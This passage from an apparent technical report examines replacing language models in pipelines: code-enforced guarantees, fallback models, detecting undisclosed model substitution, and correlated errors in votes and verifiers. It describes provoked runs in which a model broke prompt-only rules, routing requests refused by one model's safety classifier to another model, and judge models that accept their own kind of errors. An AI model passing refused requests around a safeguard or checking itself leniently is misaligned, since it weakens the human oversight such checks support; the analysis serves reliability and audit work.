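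For an ordinary confidence threshold, recalibration means choosing a new cutoff. In the mailing example, 5% of the old model's automatic answers were wrong. The team could run the new model on inputs with known answers, sort its answers by confidence and choose the lowest cutoff that brings the error rate back to 5%. It should then test the cutoff on other inputs, because a cutoff usually performs best on the inputs used to choose it. This works only if the new model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence is 0.95 for every answer, no cutoff can separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

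### Guarantees that code enforces

Some guarantees can still hold after the model is swapped because they don't depend on it. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built an agent that writes investment briefings about large Korean companies. Ordinary code selects the facts from 113 statements with recorded sources, records how it assembled each answer and checks the text for forbidden content. The language model only phrases the answer. If its output is invalid or missing, a template program writes the answer instead. This fallback is closer to Simplex than a fallback model is, because the template program is simple and predictable.

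Ahn and Kim ran three models on the same 30 questions, three times each.

| Model | Valid output at first attempt | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 of 90 | 62 of 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 of 90 | 59 of 90 |
| Total | 234 of 270 | 198 of 270 |

All 270 runs passed the checks that code enforces, which cover source links, records, follow-up questions, leaked internal data and recommendations to buy or sell. The failures were in the parts the model wrote, such as a missing reference to a selected fact or the wrong answer structure. A format check is not enough, since 12 of the 89 GPT-4.1 mini outputs that passed it must have failed some other check.

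The 73% overall pass rate probably understates how often readers received an acceptable briefing. For every model, exactly 12 fewer runs passed all checks than had valid first output. This suggests that Ahn and Kim counted all 36 template answers as failures, even when they were acceptable.

A second experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and changed only how the system enforced its rules. Each version handled 90 ordinary runs and 30 runs with questions designed to provoke a violation. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, the model broke them in all 30 provoked runs, giving investment recommendations in 15 and leaking internal data in the other 15. A separate filter stopped every violation but blocked 28 provoked runs and 4 ordinary ones. The full system stopped every violation and still gave a usable answer in all 120 runs, because it could fall back on the template.

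These guarantees cover only rules that a program can check. Ahn and Kim did not test whether the 113 statements were true, so a false one could appear in the briefing whichever model wrote it.

### Replacing one decision with a classifier

A learned replacement can be a small classifier rather than another language model. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) used one to replace the part of an agent that selects a short list of useful tools from a large catalogue. They trained the classifier, which is based on decision trees, on records of the agent's successful runs. It made the same kind of selection in under three milliseconds, while GPT-5.4 needed about 7.5 seconds and five cents for each one.

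In tests on recorded tasks, the classifier's first nine choices included 92% to 100% of the tools that successful runs had used, depending on the application. Levy and colleagues then tested it in the running agent on 24 new tasks, with up to three runs each. Task success was 27.1% with the classifier and 29.2% with GPT-5.4's selection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −18.8 to +16.7 percentage points, so the classifier could be much worse or much better, although Levy and colleagues describe the result as parity.

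More tasks would narrow the interval. The standard error of the difference was 9.1 points, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. To rule out a loss of more than five points when the measured difference is zero, the test would need about

24 × (1.96 × 9.1 ÷ 5)² ≈ 305 tasks

Based on the majority of runs for each task, both versions failed on 14 of the 24 tasks and both succeeded on 5. Only the version with GPT-5.4's selection succeeded on another 3, and only the version with the classifier's selection succeeded on the remaining 2. Levy and colleagues plausibly conclude that the selection rarely decided the outcome, but this also means that most of the tasks were a weak test of the replacement's quality.

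The classifier learned to reproduce the biases of the component it replaced, including a tendency to overlook tools that create or delete things. Levy and colleagues consider this a design goal, since they wanted a cheaper copy of a component they already trusted. But a copy is poorly suited to catching the original's mistakes, because it learned from the original's decisions.

A learned component can also become less reliable when the agent's underlying model or its tool names change. On a customer-service benchmark, a classifier trained on GPT-4.1's runs ranked 78.9% of the tools GPT-4.1 needed at the top of its list. For the same agent, a classifier trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs scored 68.3%, although the average loss across all pairs of models was 3.1 points. In another test, changing the style of tool names, such as from "send_email" to "sendEmail", reduced the classifier's score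 from 79.3% to 55.2%. The classifier had stored its usage statistics under the old names, and transferring them to the new names removed the loss. If a new model changes the agent's behaviour but not the format of its records, Levy and colleagues can retrain the classifier in about 45 seconds.

### Fallback models in use

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal fallback with a commercial model. The paper's benchmark tests whether a model can manage a team of other agents. One of the managers, Claude Fable 5, has safety classifiers that can decline a request. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic recommends passing declined requests to another Claude model, so they used Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

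A refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, so an orchestrator that reacts only to error codes would treat it as a completed step. The orchestrator has to read that field to start the fallback or report the refusal.

The fallback occurred 124 times in one run of the benchmark, mostly in a single scenario that involved network security and personal data. An unrelated software deadlock also affected that scenario, so Xiong and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on it directly, and the model passed one of six rounds. They acknowledge that the leading score listed for Fable 5 therefore combines the work of two models. Their average also doesn't measure how well the fallback works on refused requests, because almost all of those requests came from one scenario.

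An operator should decide in advance which refused requests another model may handle. If the pipeline relied on the first model to refuse certain requests, an automatic fallback could break one of the pipeline's rules without any sign in the answer.

Raj and Sahu show how a log can make a fallback visible afterwards. Their coding agent logs each run's model, prompt, number of retries, suspect packages and final answer. It labels a fallback answer as such and includes the ID of the first model's run. Someone who later finds a mistake can see which model made it and why the first model failed. Ahn and Kim also record the model and any use of the template, but keep these details out of the text that readers see. Such a log helps with an audit, but users learn of the change only if the pipeline also reports it to them.

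The package experiment also shows that the cases that reach a fallback can be hard to fix. On 86 of 300 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B still produced suspect packages after its retries. The larger Llama-3.3-70B took over in 85 of these cases and produced an acceptable answer in 14 (16.5%). Raj and Sahu infer that models from the same family share failures and recommend a fallback from another family. They did not test one, so the 84% failure rate may instead reflect difficult prompts.

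Part of that failure rate may come from the acceptance test. Programs that use the image library Pillow import it under the name PIL. The detector looked up imported names in the public package index, which also contains a separate package called "pil", and flagged that name 36 times. If some of those programs were correct, a stronger model would write the same line and fail the same test, so the recovery block would fail even though the code was right.

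### Changes that the provider does not announce

A model can also change without any action by the pipeline's operator. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The customer sees only text and has no direct way to check which model wrote it.

Special test questions may not reveal that a provider has replaced a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that the provider could recognise these questions and send only them to the genuine model, or mix answers from several models, which makes the difference harder to detect. The paper proposes a test for models with public weights, which an auditor can run independently for comparison. The substitutes it is meant to detect include a compressed version of the same model.

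*API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary returned text to detect partial substitution, where a model other than the advertised one answers some requests. Legitimate settings, such as the temperature that controls randomness, change how probable a whole batch of answers is under the advertised model, but a substitute produces individual answers that are unusual for that model at every temperature. The method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that used only the advertised model. When another model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

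If audits were independent, two of them would detect such a substitution about 90% of the time. But weekly audits with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would raise three or four false alarms a year. Changes that affect a much smaller share of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, could easily go undetected.

A pipeline's operator mainly needs to know whether the stage still works. Running a fixed set of the stage's past inputs every week can reveal a change in behaviour, whatever the cause. This test can't prove that the provider replaced the model, and it will miss a change that affects only other inputs.

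### How to qualify a replacement

The most useful test runs the old and new models on the same inputs, for example 300 saved from the stage where the new model will work. This paired test shows which results changed as well as the overall accuracy.

| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 262 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 8 |

The new model is correct 280 times and the old one 274, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 12 inputs that only the old model handled correctly deserve more attention. If they all involve refunds, for example, the team could keep the old model for refunds or add a check.

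Some differences would appear even without a swap, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, repeated runs with GPT-5.4's selection agreed on success or failure 93% of the time, while the two versions of the agent agreed on 79% of tasks. The team can get a similar baseline by running the old model twice.

A test of the new model should count wrong answers given without a warning separately from refusals and reported failures. It should also run the model's output through the later stages, with recalibrated thresholds, because a change that looks harmless in one stage may cause errors in a later one. If the new model will take over unfinished tasks, the test inputs need to include histories the old model wrote.

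Even a test with no failures leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time follows from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a stage handles 300 cases without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a stage that runs 10,000 times a month would still fail about 100 times. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 cases without a failure.

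The bound covers only failures that the grader can detect. If the grader misses half of them, 300 clean cases limit the true rate to about 2%. Repeated questions add less information than new ones. Ahn and Kim found no violations in 270 runs, which would give a bound of 1.1% if the runs were independent. But the runs used only 30 questions, and treating them as 30 independent cases gives a bound of 9.5%. If code enforces a rule, inspecting the code can give stronger assurance than either bound.

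The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so the choice of test inputs depends on what triggers the fallback. Ordinary inputs are suitable if the fallback covers outages, but if it covers refusals or rejected answers, the team needs inputs that the first model refused or got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B never exhausted its retries on Raj and Sahu's 20 data-engineering prompts, so testing on similar prompts would have provided little evidence about the difficult cases that reached the larger model.

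Such cases can take a long time to collect. If the first model fails once in 1,000 runs and the stage runs 10,000 times a month, the fallback receives ten cases a month, so collecting 300 would take two and a half years. The team can save every failed input for later tests and write more like them. To test how the fallback would perform during an outage, the team can send it copies of normal requests and grade the answers without delivering them.

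## Do different models fail differently enough for a swap or a vote to help?

A fallback model works mainly on inputs that the first model has failed on, so its error rate on those inputs matters more than its average. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on 5% of the first model's failures, and the share of all inputs on which both fail is

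0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's failures, the share is

0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

or eight times as high. Out of 10,000 inputs, the first model fails on 500. If a check detects all 500 failures, the fallback model rescues 475 of them in the first case and 300 in the second.

For the same reason, a less accurate model can be the better fallback. A model that is wrong on 10% of all inputs, but on only 15% of the inputs the first model gets wrong, would leave 0.75% of inputs without a correct answer, compared with 2%.

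A paired test measures this conditional rate directly. In the earlier example of 300 saved inputs, the new model was wrong on 20 (6.7%), including 8 of the 26 that the old model had got wrong (31%). With only 26 such inputs, the true conditional rate could be from about 15% to 50%.

Even two models with nothing in common can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 12.5% of inputs are hard, and each model independently fails on 40% of those and on none of the others. Each model is then wrong on 0.125 × 0.4 = 5% of all inputs, and both are wrong on 0.125 × 0.4² = 2%. If the first model fails, the input must be hard, so the second is more likely to fail too. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee used this kind of reasoning in 1985 to show that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently.

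### Programs written separately from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee were responding to N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis had proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs all the programs on every input and delivers the majority's output. Unlike a recovery block, this design needs no acceptance test, because the programs check each other. If three programs each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on

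3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on one million random inputs. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

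*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. Each of 23 models, spread over five agent systems, was tested with three programming languages, which gave 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, 12 produced no usable program, five produced a program that crashed, and four produced a program that gave wrong outputs.

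The 48 programs then ran on one million inputs, and a reference program supplied the correct outputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 also contains them. If the given radius is 8, these programs wrongly report that the points do not fit.

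This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, so changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent it. But none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so the choice of agent may still matter.

A few other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and the program and the reference used different interpretations. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared failures to find unclear passages in a specification.

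### How a vote can help even when failures coincide

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting with every group of three programs. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and groups of three failed on 131. About 68% of the 17,296 groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting helped because it removes faults that only one member of a group has. It cannot remove a fault that two members share. The published counts fit a population in which 18 programs share one fault that affects 419 inputs. A group fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of them, each of which can be combined with any of the 30 other programs, and 816 ways to choose three:

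153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406

In the experiment, 5,452 groups failed at least once. The remaining 46 groups are consistent with two further programs sharing ten other failures, because that pair forms a group with each of the other 46 programs.

One program had a separate fault and failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419, because the other two members outvoted it. This program accounts for more than half of the single-program average of 387 failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, and groups of three about 123 by the same reconstruction. Voting would still help, but much less than it appears to when this program is included.

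On the 419 inputs that trigger the shared fault, 37.5% of single programs and 31% of groups are wrong. A vote of all 48 programs would be right on these inputs, because only 18 have the fault. If most programs in a large collection had the fault, a vote would be wrong on these inputs more often than a single program.

A single failure-free program would have done better than the average vote, but the 200 acceptance tests could not distinguish the 27 failure-free programs from the other 21. Voting is therefore most useful when a team has several candidates that look equally good and no test that can separate them.

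### How much of the possible gain does voting achieve?

The million-input experiment used only one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests, then calculated how often single programs and majority votes passed all the remaining tests for a problem. On average, single programs did so 88% of the time, votes of three 90% and votes of five 91%.

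To separate the effect of correlated failures from the quality of the programs, they calculated

effectiveness of voting = actual gain ÷ gain expected if failures were independent

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models recovered more of the possible gain than using several programs from one model. Different languages helped less, and different prompts made little difference. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in votes of three. But no combination beat the best single model. Votes combining GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini passed every test in 97% of cases, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

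These results contradict the common assumption that repeated calls to one model fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a voting design for business use, makes this assumption for calls with different random seeds. If it held, a majority vote of five samples, each with a 5% error rate, would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Changing the seed can remove a random error, but it is less likely to correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats on every attempt.

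Programs can also share a fault without failing the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 partly correct programs. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of test failures, but most made the same mistake of reasoning from totals, such as the grid's size, instead of from the layout. A statistic based only on test results can therefore make faults look more diverse than they are.

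### Shared errors outside programming

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models in their data), this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

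Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Picking a fallback model from another company therefore helps but doesn't guarantee different errors.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Some of the excess agreement may come from misleading options that would fool many people too. The cause of the agreement matters for explaining the errors, but a vote fails to correct them whatever the cause.

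Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two models that are usually right will agree often by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

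Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models' failure patterns differed more from those of other models. The two findings may be compatible. Weak models often made the same simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and stronger models avoided these errors. The studies also measure different things, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. So it is too early to assume that better models always make more similar mistakes.

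Shared errors can limit what a vote gains, as a test from October 2026 shows. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, about ten points better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote failed to select a correct answer that was available.

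Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Unequal quality probably contributed too, because votes from models with less than 60% accuracy counted as much as the best model's vote. Some errors also occurred because a few of the hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received, so switching models would not have supplied the missing information.

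### What pairwise comparisons leave out

The conditional failure rate is enough to judge a single fallback, but it doesn't determine how a vote of three will perform. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and each pair is wrong together on 4. This can happen in at least two ways:

| Number of inputs | All pairs share the same 4 failures | Each pair shares 4 different failures |
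|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair wrong together | 4 | 4 |
| All three wrong | 4 | 0 |
| At least two wrong | 4 | 12 |

If models that fail together give the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong on 4 inputs in the first case and 12 in the second. In the second case, the vote does worse than any single model, even though at least one model is right on every input.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often all models in a collection are wrong. If a system always delivers one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed

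1 − share of inputs on which every model is wrong

This holds for votes and for routers, which choose a model for each input. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a mathematics test. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 (7.9%). These counts are small, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

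How often every model failed the same question depended heavily on the question's format. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions of the same test, every model failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With only four options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. Most pipeline stages have no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make joint failure look rarer than it would be in use.

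Mathematical models of voting can also be too optimistic about joint failure. A common one assumes that a hidden factor affects all models on each input. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that under this assumption, any positive correlation leaves some errors that no number of additional models can remove. If the correlation in the hidden factor is ρ, the remaining error rate is

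Φ(Φ⁻¹(average error rate) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, the vote is still wrong on about 1% of inputs with infinitely many models. Chen fitted a model of this type to the MATH-500 results. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed 5.2%.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates how much a vote's failure rate can vary when the samples' individual failure rate and pairwise correlation are fixed. In its example, samples fail 5.5% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.12. If the correlation comes from occasional events that give every sample the same outcome, a very large vote fails on 0.7% of inputs. Other patterns with the same two figures could produce failure rates of up to 3.1%.

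Choosing the right model for each input could avoid many of these errors but is difficult. On an easier mix of tests, Chen found that the best single model answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and a perfect router would have answered 96.7% correctly. None of four real routers reliably improved on always using the best model. One of them, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the best model.

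Simple voting usually did worse than the best model in the group. Across all 455 groups of three from 15 models, it scored 10 percentage points below the best member on a hard test and 2 points below on the easier mix. But when the members had similar accuracy, voting among three different models beat voting among three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average. The evidence therefore favours a small group of similarly accurate models that make different errors over a large group of any available models.

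### Verifiers that share the model's errors

A second model can also serve as a verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined this in a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much a verifier would improve results if the first model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

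Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 88% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 18 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is 9 points.

Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family (a developer's line of related models) and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may also help less because reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to find in a second check.

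*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every verifier it tested on questions about medical images was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The study hid which model had written each answer, and the difference remained after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

A judge model can also miss errors made by a related model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more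 accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Swapping the model being checked can therefore make an unchanged verifier less effective. If a pipeline uses a Claude model to check a GPT model and then falls back from the GPT model to another Claude model, the verifier may accept more wrong answers. The team should measure the verifier's error rate separately for each model it checks.

### What disagreement and agreement reveal

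If a question has only one correct answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement can therefore reveal an error without ground truth, but it doesn't show which model, if either, is right.

The two models from the start of this section show how useful the alarm is. The table assumes that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

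| Out of 10,000 inputs | Independent errors | Second model fails on 40% of the first's failures |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Models disagree | 960 | 680 |
| First model's errors that disagreement reveals | 485 (97%) | 380 (76%) |
| Models agree | 9,040 | 9,320 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 15 (0.2% of agreements) | 120 (1.3% of agreements) |

With correlated errors, the two models still disagree on three quarters of the first model's errors, and the first model is wrong in 56% of all disagreements. Someone would have to investigate 680 cases, which may be worthwhile for payments but not for routine summaries. When the models agree, the chance of an error falls from 5% to 1.3%, so agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct. But a team that assumed the errors were independent would expect that chance to be only 0.2%.

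Agreement is much weaker evidence on hard inputs. In the example where each model fails on 40% of hard inputs, both are right on 36% and give the same wrong answer on 0.4² × 0.6 = 9.6%, so about 21% of their agreements are wrong. A pipeline that consults a second model only after a failed check or a low confidence score will send it mostly hard inputs.

The second model also has to be good enough for its disagreement to be informative. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares how well signals from a second model and the first model's own uncertainty distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In four pairings where the second model was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the first, the better of two cross-model signals outperformed the first model's uncertainty. The first model's uncertainty worked better in three pairings where the models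 had similar accuracy. All the models were small, with at most about eight billion weights.

Disagreement is easiest to use when a program can compare the answers, as with a total, a date or a category. Two written explanations of falling sales can differ in every sentence and both be right, so a pipeline should compare the figures in them instead of the wording. The models also need separate access to the evidence, because two models that read the same truncated table will produce the same false total.
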